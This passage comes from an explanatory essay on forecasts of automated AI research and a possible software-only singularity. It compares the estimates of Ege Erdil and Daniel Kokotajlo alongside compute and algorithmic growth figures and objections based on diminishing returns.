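Tillman and Davidson discuss another obstacle, which is that some algorithms, like the transformer, help only at large scale. A million automated researchers with small experiment budgets might test the next such algorithm, see little benefit and move on.

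### The November 2026 debate

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel put these questions to Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. Erdil said they differ mainly over the "software-only singularity," in which AI systems with a fixed pool of chips and roughly fixed data keep finding ways to use them better. The result might be ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years because he doesn't think the evidence supports a higher estimate. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

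The claim implies a very large gain in effective compute. Ten years of the current trend include a 10-million-fold increase in training compute and a 60-million-fold gain from algorithms, and on a fixed pool of chips, software would have to deliver both. This makes Erdil's low probability easier to understand, although progress might well have slowed in the later years of the trend anyway.

Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. Progress would then probably accelerate a lot, and current weaknesses, such as the need for enormous amounts of data, would disappear fairly quickly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel similarly expects automated research to compress a great deal of progress into one year. Part of the argument is that AI research resembles the mathematics AI now excels at,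 because persistent search turns up many improvements and results are easy to check. But checking an idea in AI research often requires training a model, so the comparison is weakest where chips are scarce.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarizes the writer Ramez Naam's objection that, because of diminishing returns, continued acceleration would require exponentially more compute and money. METR, however, found that the growth rate of training compute had not risen when Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports that some skeptics reply that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

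Both observations can be true if much of the added compute went to experiments and to AI agents doing research. To separate the effects, Anthropic would have to publish how much compute it used for each purpose. If progress has doubled in speed and stays that fast without further hardware gains, the formula's tenfold gain brings the date forward by only about four months.

Hardware improvements have much less time to affect AI progress on Kokotajlo's schedule than on Erdil's. If AI automates its own research in 2027, companies will have already installed or ordered most of the chips involved. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. By then, 49% yearly growth would have made a dollar's worth of chips nearly 180 times as powerful.
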